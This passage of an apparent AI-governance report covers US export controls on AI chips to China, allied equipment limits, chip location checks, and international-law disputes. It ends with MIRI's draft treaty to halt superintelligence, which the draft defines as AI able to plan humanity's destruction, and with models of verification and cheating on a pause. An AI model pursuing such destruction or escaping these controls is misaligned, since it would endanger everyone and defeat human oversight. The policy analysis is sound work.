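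The two governments' powers could also conflict. Anthropic avoided this problem in June because the American order came seven weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began. If Washington repeated the order today for a model on sale in Europe, the Commission could demand access to evaluate the model and fine the developer for refusing. But almost all of the Commission's evaluators would be foreign nationals, so the developer would need an American licence to give them access. The developer could argue that a refusal forced on it by American law was neither intentional nor negligent, but the Commission, and then a European court, would judge that argument.

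## US export controls on AI chips for China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. No other state has done as much to slow a rival's AI development by limiting its compute. The controls act at an earlier stage than the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, because a developer without enough chips cannot train a large model. But the US government has loosened the controls when it preferred to sell chips.

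### Rule changes since October 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence for chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

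Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did the main AI arithmetic as fast as the restricted A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly, so Nvidia could sell them to China without a licence. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended these licence-free sales a year after the first rule. According to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*, officials also extended the restrictions to Middle Eastern countries and to overseas companies with Chinese headquarters.

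In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to its export controls, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues concurrent rules* describes. This stacked memory feeds data to AI processors, which would otherwise sit idle much of the time. A month later the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains that buyers who accepted safety and security conditions could still have obtained chips. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

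Donald Trump's policy on chip sales to China changed quickly. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet the export limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from AI chips sold in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. In December 2025, Trump approved sales of the H200, which is several times faster than the H20.

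### How a chip comes to need a licence

BIS rates chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so its TPP is the same.

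A chip normally needs a licence for China once its TPP reaches 4,800. A weaker chip can also need one if it packs a lot of performance into a small area, because a buyer could combine many of them. The manufacturers' published speeds give these approximate figures:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Policy for China in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Licences available since 2025 |
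| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review, with conditions |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review, with conditions |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

Nvidia's H20 chip is well below the export-control threshold of 4,800 for total processing performance. BIS still wrote to Nvidia in April 2025 requiring a licence to export it to China, and the letter also covered other chips with equally fast memory or connections. An exporter can therefore face a sudden licence requirement even for a chip below the published thresholds.

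The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the current policy for the H200. The Bureau previously presumed that it would refuse a licence, but it now reviews applications case by case if a chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received for domestic use.

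The US government also collects 25 per cent on these chip sales, though reports disagree on how. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* lists a 25 per cent cut of revenue among the licence conditions, while Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes a 25 per cent tariff on chips entering the United States on their way to China. The tariff account is more plausible, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the chips have to enter the country for testing.

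The controls depend on the buyer as well as the chip. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence for exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country. Its Entity List names organisations to which exporters generally may not ship without a licence. These restrictions don't always work. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) cites a Reuters report that a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October despite being on an export blacklist.

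### The foreign direct product rule

Export laws usually apply to goods leaving the country that passed them. Most of Nvidia's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, but American law applies to them through the foreign direct product rule. Broadly, a foreign-made item comes under US controls if it is made directly from specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment comes from such technology. Separate versions of the rule specify which products, buyers and destinations it covers. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so the rule can apply to nearly every advanced chip.

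Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI processor and sends the design to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. If BIS has put the Chinese company on the Entity List with a "footnote 4" designation, TSMC needs an American licence to deliver the finished chips because it makes them with American machines. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* reports that BIS gave this designation to two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all.

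A chip designer can try to hide who the real customer is. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made component in an AI processor from Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, which had been under American restrictions for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) then required manufacturers and chip packagers to check their customers more carefully.

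The United States can make TSMC comply with its export controls without sending inspectors into Taiwan. If TSMC refused, the US government could fine it, and the company could lose American machines, software and customers.

### Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking equipment

In October 2022 the United States also restricted exports of American chipmaking machines to China. The restrictions would have achieved much less if Chinese factories could have bought Dutch and Japanese machines instead, so American officials pressed both governments to adopt their own limits. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July. In September the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which print circuits through a layer of water. The Dutch had withheld licences to export ASML's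 best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China since 2019.

Japan's and the Netherlands' export rules don't name China, and both governments describe them as their own security policy. This is legally accurate, but the timing leaves little doubt that the United States influenced them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American control to foreign-made equipment but exempted exports from countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that had suitable controls. A government could therefore keep control of its own exports if it matched American policy closely enough.

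Congress may now remove much of that choice. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes the Match Act as a bill that would compel allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the Dutch company ASML expects about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China, so the US policy would cost it heavily.

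### Where the controls stood in December 2026

Nvidia may export the H200 to China under licence but has stopped doing so. Head Topics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) reports that by 11 May the US Bureau of Industry and Security had approved the export of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3,444,160 that applicants had requested. Tencent received approval for 150,000. Alibaba requested roughly 950,000 and received approval for 75,000, according to Business Today.

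However, the records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Beijing itself restricted imports because it wanted companies to buy Chinese processors. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing began admitting limited numbers of H200s in August, but about 600,000 were still waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to Financial Express. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. That would be only $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, far below the price of an H200, so most of the waiting chips cannot have been part of that quarter's sales.

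Nvidia said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping licensed H200 chips to China and gave no reason. The halt may have had little effect on China at first, since a researcher cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) said that China had already largely refused to accept them.

A rule that BIS released the day before could matter more. Chinese companies had been renting banned chips in Southeast Asia, which was legal because the chips never entered China. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. If the data centre's operator won't disclose enough about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows. Data centres already above the limit have 90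 days to obtain a licence or risk losing future supplies.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit on remote access at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 750 H100s would need about 386 days to perform 10^25 operations, the point at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips for modest work but could hardly train a frontier model. It might spread the work over several data centres, but the rule counts linked data centres together.

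The rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. Congress may go further. Eastland reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Match Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill, which still had to pass. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip exports, and the Chip Security Act would require checks on where chips are.

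### How much compute reaches Chinese developers

Researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, compiled public data on about 500 AI supercomputers in 2025. The United States had roughly 75 per cent of the computing performance in the data and China had 15 per cent, but the researchers estimated that the data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. Chinese owners have good reason to hide restricted chips, and a count by location treats a cluster that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia as Malaysian.

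Miller, a historian of the chip industry, writes in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that Chinese technology companies get a fifth of their AI computing power from rented overseas capacity. He thought the share could have reached a third in 2027 as new data centres opened. He cites "credible estimates" without naming them, so readers cannot check the method.

Smuggling is harder still to measure. The think tank CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody records illegal deliveries, so analysts must infer the total from cases that reporters and investigators find. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said there was no evidence of smuggling. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang reverses stance, concedes chip diversion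 to China* reports that, according to a congressman who questioned him, Huang accepted in December 2026 that some chips had reached China.

Finished models may also contain evidence of the chips used to train them. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggested training on Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than the H200 and which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. This is useful evidence of the type of chip, but it doesn't show where the chips were, and a Chinese company could have rented them legally in Malaysia.

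Chinese factories cannot yet make up the shortage. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Miller expects Huawei's 2027 output to have 4 per cent of the total capability of Nvidia's, mainly because Huawei's suppliers lack the best chipmaking machines. This comparison exaggerates the gap between US and Chinese supplies because Nvidia supplies most of the world, but the shortage is evidently large.

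### Why a gap between models does not show that controls caused it

Epoch AI has also compared American and Chinese models using an index that combines many benchmark scores. It measured how long a Chinese model took to match each level that an American model reached first. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the delay averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

The seven-month gap can't simply be attributed to export controls. American companies were ahead before October 2022, and they had more money and more experience with large models. Chinese developers also bought H800s legally until late 2023, so the stricter rules had little time to affect the earlier models in the sample. The gap could also understate the effect of the controls, because Chinese developers can learn from published American research and train their models on the answers of American ones. They might keep up in benchmark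 scores but have too few chips to serve customers or run as many experiments.

Measuring the effect would require knowing how China would have done without the controls, which nobody can observe. Statements from the companies are better evidence than the gap itself. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November 2026 rule "sets everyone back in China", The Indian Express reports. Both men would like the restrictions lifted, but a company president also has reasons not to tell investors his business is falling behind.

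### Buying time or speeding up Chinese self-sufficiency

Supporters say the controls delay Chinese AI development, which matters most if AI systems are about to speed up AI research. A country that is a year behind at that point might never catch up. The resulting chip shortage also forces Chinese companies to choose between training new models and serving customers, even if their engineers are as good as their American rivals.

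The main objection is that the controls guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers. Huawei would find it much harder to sell an inferior processor if Alibaba could freely buy Nvidia's. Huang made a similar argument when he lobbied for the H200, and Kessler defended the sales by saying they would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem".

China would probably pursue self-sufficiency in chips whatever the United States did. It set targets for domestic chip production in 2015, long before these controls, and it has held back American H200 chips that Washington was willing to sell. Still, the controls may have made Chinese companies more willing to help with this effort, because companies that have lost a supplier once will accept a worse chip from a supplier less likely to be cut off.

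The equipment controls will largely determine whether this demand leads to more chips. Chinese factories can have plenty of orders and still be unable to make enough good processors. If China learns to build its own lithography machines, the United States will lose most of its leverage, and the controls will have helped fund those machines by giving Chinese toolmakers a captive market. Huawei's output is 4 per cent of Nvidia's, so it doesn't seem close to catching up, which for now favours supporters of the controls.

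Washington also gives up another kind of leverage when it stops Chinese companies from renting chips. Miller notes that some analysts wanted China to depend on rented compute so that the United States could threaten to withdraw it, a threat Washington can no longer use once it has cut off access.

Slowing China's AI development through export controls has limited value for people who want all frontier development to slow down. American developers get the chips that China does not, and may use their lead to go faster.

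### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act is meant to catch smuggling after a sale. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods under the bill: inspections of the buyer's site, statements from companies about where their chips are, and location signals from the chips.

A chip's location could be checked without satellite navigation by timing its replies to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip in Beijing would take at least 45 milliseconds to reach a server in Singapore. An owner can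 delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer without copying the key into another device or otherwise defeating the chip's security.

The method is less precise over short distances. A server in Hong Kong could not easily distinguish a chip in the same city from one across the border in Shenzhen. The method also cannot identify who is using a chip, so it would not detect a Chinese company that rents computing power in Malaysia.

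The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the proposed mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster says the company put nothing in writing.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the version a House committee passed in March allows "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random. An owner who knows the date could move chips in or out beforehand. Rehman says she has no legal training, but this objection does not require any. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the first requirement.

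The United States can require chips to transmit a location signal as a condition of sale, but its inspectors need the host country's consent to visit a data centre. Foreign buyers may worry that such chips can do more than report their location. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, and Nvidia denied installing any. A treaty body could use the same technology, but states would have to agree on who receives the signals.

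### Whether refusing to sell chips is unlawful intervention

The judges in the Nicaragua case did not consider even a general trade embargo a breach of the customary rule on non-intervention. A refusal to sell one class of chips is much narrower. China may decide for itself whether to develop AI, but that freedom does not give it a right to American hardware.

China's best answer is that the US refusal to sell takes away its choice, because nobody else can supply comparable chips in large numbers. But by that reasoning, a supplier would have a duty to keep selling simply because it had outcompeted the others.

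The United States has also used some controls to bargain with China. As part of the two countries' trade truce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule extending restrictions to the affiliates of companies on US restricted-party lists. Offering to lift a control in return for a concession looks more like economic pressure than simply refusing to supply does. The US embargo on Nicaragua also looked like economic pressure, and the International Court of Justice did not regard it as a breach of the customary principle of non-intervention.

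Third countries may have a stronger complaint than China. The Vanguard USA reports that under the November rule the Commerce Department will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions. If it threatened Malaysia with these restrictions to change how Malaysia regulates data centres, it would be using a threat to influence Malaysia's own policy. The Match Act could put the Netherlands in a similar position. Lawyers disagree about whether such threats are coercion, and governments that comply quietly, as allies often do, are unlikely to bring a case that would settle the question.

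### Whether the American purpose matters

The official aim of the controls has been to preserve the United States' technological lead. The January 2026 rule cites "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority", and its conditions are meant to keep the destination country's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Neither administration has presented the controls as a way to stop dangerous AI everywhere, which would have required restricting American companies too.

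This purpose makes little difference to whether the controls are intervention. The United States could not excuse coercion by pointing to a good motive, and its refusal to sell chips does not become coercive just because it wants to compete. Intent could matter more to a government that shares Germany's view that coercion requires an intention to intervene. China could cite the American statements as evidence that the United States meant to restrict China's development, not merely to keep certain goods at home, but it would still have to show that the controls were coercive.

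A country that asks a rival to slow AI development for everyone's safety is more credible if it accepts limits too. China can point out that the United States has restricted China's access to compute for four years while helping American companies build as much as they can.

### China's case at the World Trade Organization

China's clearest legal complaint is under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, because the United States has agreed not to restrict exports to other members except in permitted cases. On 12 December 2022, China began case DS615 by requesting consultations. It argued, among other things, that the chip controls broke this commitment and the duty not to discriminate between members.

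The United States replied that the WTO could not review questions of national security. It relies on Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lets a member take action it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests.

But the article also requires the action to relate to nuclear materials, to trade in arms or other goods that supply a military establishment, or to a time of war or "other emergency in international relations". In a 2019 dispute between Russia and Ukraine, a WTO panel held that panels could check whether such an emergency existed. It also held that members had to act in good faith and give a minimally plausible explanation of how their measures protected security. Three days before China brought its case, panels rejected the American security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs because they found no such emergency.

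The United States would have a better defence for chips than it had for steel. AI chips have military uses, and it could cite buyers such as the university linked to the Chinese military as evidence that exports risk supplying a military establishment. China would answer that most of the chips go to companies that sell advertising, games and chatbots. A measure that mainly protects a commercial lead is harder to connect with essential security, and the tariff on H200s and the priority for American customers would help China show that Washington also had commercial aims. Those aims wouldn't disprove a security purpose, since a government can have a security interest and still charge for a permitted sale.

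China's WTO complaint, DS615, has produced no ruling. Even if a panel agreed with China, the United States could keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has had no members since late 2020 because Washington has blocked appointments.

### Objections to American control over foreign production

Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) quotes a Chinese official who called the November rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". "Long-arm jurisdiction" is China's usual term for American laws that govern conduct abroad. That objection is better founded than the charge of coercion.

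A state may regulate its own territory and companies, but TSMC is a foreign company operating abroad. The foreign direct product rule bases US jurisdiction on TSMC's use of American technology, which may have been exported years earlier. The United States argues that buyers accepted the technology subject to US export law, and that the destination of advanced chips affects American security. Critics reply that this reasoning would let a country control factories across the world because it had once sold them equipment.

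European governments objected to similar claims in 1982, when Ronald Reagan tried to stop companies in Europe from using American technology to build a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community told Washington that the measures violated international law. A Dutch court ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver its equipment despite the ban, and Reagan withdrew the measures that November. Four decades later, the Netherlands adopted its own controls instead of contesting American ones, so the decision was formally Dutch and there was no new legal dispute.

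### Chinese export restrictions in reply

China can withhold goods that American chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need. In December 2024 it responded to tighter chip controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The ban also covered superhard materials and brought stricter checks on graphite, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium.

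China restricted exports of seven rare earth elements in April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs. That October it also claimed control over some foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. This measure resembled the US foreign direct product rule, which China opposes, but China suspended it within weeks as part of its trade truce with the United States. The Straits Times credits the rare earth restrictions with helping make Washington back down in the trade war, so they may have been more effective than any complaint to the WTO.

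China needs much the same legal arguments as the United States. Customary law also allows China to refuse to sell, but under trade rules it would have to rely on a security exception. To justify its restrictions as countermeasures in the strict legal sense, it must first show that the American controls broke an obligation to China. In 2014 the WTO ruled against earlier Chinese limits on rare earth exports, though China had defended those on environmental rather than security grounds.

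China threatened further measures after the November 2026 rule but kept the truce. It extended the suspension of its mineral export ban until 27 January 2027, though VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that exports to American military users remain prohibited and ordinary licensing still applies. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thought China should hold off on reimposing rare earth controls because reimposing them would wreck the truce, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The truce expires on 10 January unless both governments extend it.

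## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence and its use against non-members

American export controls slow China's AI developers but leave American ones free to speed up, whereas a treaty could stop both. One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, whose leaders think that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. No government has adopted the text, and Scher and colleagues call many of its numbers guesses.

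The draft treaty would halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers can reliably make such a system pursue the goals its makers intend. Its proponents argue that governments would not tolerate a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from any other industry. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million will find the treaty absurdly out of proportion to the risk, even if its articles fit together well.

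The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such an AI, so the articles limit the compute and research that go into training runs.

### A council of two

The United States and China are the only founding members of the Executive Council, which governs the agreement by consensus and may admit others. The Council appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff keep the chip registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency the head can change a limit at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

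Other members can recommend amendments, but only the Council can adopt them, and the amended text then binds everyone. By comparison, 35 countries sit on the board of the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. Scher and colleagues reply that these two countries are the centres of frontier development and that a small council can act quickly. Both points are true, but governments such as those of France or India might still refuse to join on those terms.

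The consensus requirement also lets either of the two founding governments block Council action against itself. Either could block a challenge inspection on its own territory, in which inspectors must get into a suspected site within 24 hours, or a finding that it had broken the agreement. The authors expect each government to rely on its own intelligence services instead, and the technical body would pass both governments everything it collects.

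Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a member state. The paper suggests copying the arrangement used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

### The limits on training and chips

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
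| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it in writing; only listed methods allowed |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions such as medical technology and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |
| Owning a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Owner must keep it in a declared, monitored facility |

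The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk but still lets companies proceed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the draft's limit. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. The draft sets the limit low because nobody can predict what a model of a given size will be able to do, and because better methods will produce more capable models from the same number of operations.

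A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show inspectors all its code and data. The inspectors could not take copies, but the company would still reveal its trade secrets to officials from the two countries where its strongest competitors are based.

The figure of 16 chips follows from simple arithmetic. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Sixteen of them at half that speed do about 7.9 × 10^15 a second, so the time to reach the monitored level is:

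10^22 ÷ (7.9 × 10^15) ≈ 1.26 million seconds, or about two weeks

Reaching the banned level takes a hundred times longer than the monitored level, about four years. Scher and colleagues give half these times because they assume 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast. Either way, someone with an unregistered cluster could easily reach the monitored level but would need years to reach the banned one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

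Larger hidden clusters are a much bigger problem. A thousand H100 chips would pass 10^24 operations in 23 days. The authors think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They do not think a model trained with 10^24 operations using current methods would be dangerous, so one secret run of that size would be a breach but hardly a catastrophe. The same thousand chips would need more than six years to reach 10^26 operations, roughly the scale of the largest training runs by 2025.

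An offender could also combine small clusters. Ten clusters of 15 chips, each too small to require registration, could pass 10^24 FLOP in about five months if linked over the internet. The draft therefore treats networked chips as one cluster and restricts research into training across scattered sites.

Members would have 120 days to find and register their clusters, and would update the register every 90 days. Private owners could keep their chips, though some might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Monitoring of new chips would begin in the factory, and the Council could cap how many the world produces each year.

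Inspectors would then have to distinguish training, which the draft limits, from the ordinary use of finished models, which it allows. Chips that train a model together must exchange data much faster than chips that only run one, so slow cables between them can prevent large-scale training. Inspectors could also watch power consumption or rerun a sample of the declared work. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The paper uses an estimate that chips able to report their own use reliably to a distant inspector would take another two to five years to develop.

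### Why the draft restricts research

A cap on compute would not hold for long by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. After n years, a capability that costs 10^24 operations today would cost 10^24 ÷ 3^n. It would fall below 10^22 when 3^n exceeds 100:

n > ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

A model that the treaty bans today would then need no approval, and 16 chips could train it in two weeks. To keep the same control over capabilities, inspectors would have to search for ever smaller clusters and eventually check home computers. The authors think this would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, by itself cut the compute needed for training by a factor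 of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

The draft therefore restricts research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would sort this research into work it monitors and work it prohibits. Members could not allow anyone to fund, publish or teach the prohibited work. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

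The paper concedes that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and the boundary of a ban would be hard to draw, because a faster way to train a model that reads X-rays might work for any model. A ban also would not stop progress completely. If it reduced the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.3, the hundredfold fall would take more than 17 years. That would be a great gain, but a halt might need to last several decades, so the technical body would have to keep lowering its limits.

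### Checking for secret work

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper by the draft's lead author, lists 28 methods governments could use to check such research limits, including interviews, international search warrants and sting operations. Scher includes polygraphs but notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening.

Known AI companies are the easiest to check. Resident auditors could work inside them, as American nuclear inspectors do at power plants. Software could screen a company's code and report only possible violations, so the company's other secrets would stay protected. Inspectors could also check any training on registered chips for unfamiliar methods, and so catch a secret discovery when somebody tried to use it on a large scale.

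Scher considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem. He cites research on the algorithms behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced about half of the innovations with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, half the number at which the draft requires registration. Much forbidden research could therefore use chips that nobody has to declare. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so secret researchers would eventually want more chips, which would make them easier to find.

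He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are the most promising tools against secret projects. The draft requires members to offer asylum to informants and their families. Governments could also pay informants a share of penalties, as the American securities regulator does when it awards them 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so a secret project would have to recruit from a group small enough for intelligence agencies to watch.

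This advantage disappears if AI systems can do the research themselves, because a secret project then needs chips but hardly any people who might talk. When MIRI published the draft, its authors thought existing models probably could not help much in creating superintelligence. Less than a year later, Dario Amodei wrote that AI systems had begun to help build their successors. Verification has become harder with delay, as the draft's authors warned it would.

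In reply to the objection about secret projects, they argue that several imperfect methods together would deter most cheating. This is convincing for large data centres but much less so for small ones. They accept that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a hidden project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and racing.

### How long two rivals would keep a pause

Even perfect inspectors would be useless if the gains from cheating were too large. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long two rivals would both prefer a verified pause to a race. Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind the leader. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which supply 81 per cent of its progress at first. If only the leader stops, the follower soon has less to copy and takes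 12 months to catch up.

If both stop, the gap between their models stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. After two years the follower has 16 times as much compute as when it stopped, which in his model makes its research four times as fast. If it then starts to cheat while the leader remains paused, it catches up in 5.7 months instead of 12. The leader therefore has less time to detect the cheating and respond, without any visible change to warn it.

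The second part of the model is a game in which each government chooses whether to pause or advance. Each scores 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A government that cheats without being caught in time scores 3.2. If its rival catches it in time, the rival restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only the 1.0 of a race. With a chance p of timely detection, cheating does not pay if:

3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p ≤ 2.5, which means p ≥ 0.32

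Monitoring has to achieve that 32 per cent chance of detection before the follower catches up, so it must become more intensive as the catch-up time shrinks. Each government gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing and will not spend more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, a government that spends 1.5 on monitoring needs at least 6.9 months to reach 32 per cent. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth to either side.

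| Assumption | Last month in which both would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has the leader's compute but is still six months behind | Never worthwhile |

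Gan says the payoffs are illustrative, and he has no evidence for how much governments value survival or control, so 18.9 months is not a forecast for any treaty. He also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. The more useful result is that the time to respond can shrink even while the gap between two countries' models stays steady. This holds as long as compute keeps growing and the other terms stay the same.

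MIRI's draft could slow this clock, because the Council may cap chip production and the research limits cover more efficient chips. But Gan's 32 per cent chance of being caught is only enough to make cheating not worth the risk. A government that cheated anyway would have a 68 per cent chance of success, which would not reassure people who believe that a single superintelligence would kill everyone.

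The rival's threat to restart is also less believable if a race is that dangerous. When Gan uses the risks from the scenario behind his model, where a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to cheating. At that level of risk, both sides would keep the pause only between months 6.1 and 10.4. MIRI puts the danger even higher, and its draft treaty threatens the cheat's data centres instead of a resumed race.

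### Leaving the agreement

A halt needs some way to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none defined a success condition that would end the whole treaty. They mostly set out how an unhappy member may leave.

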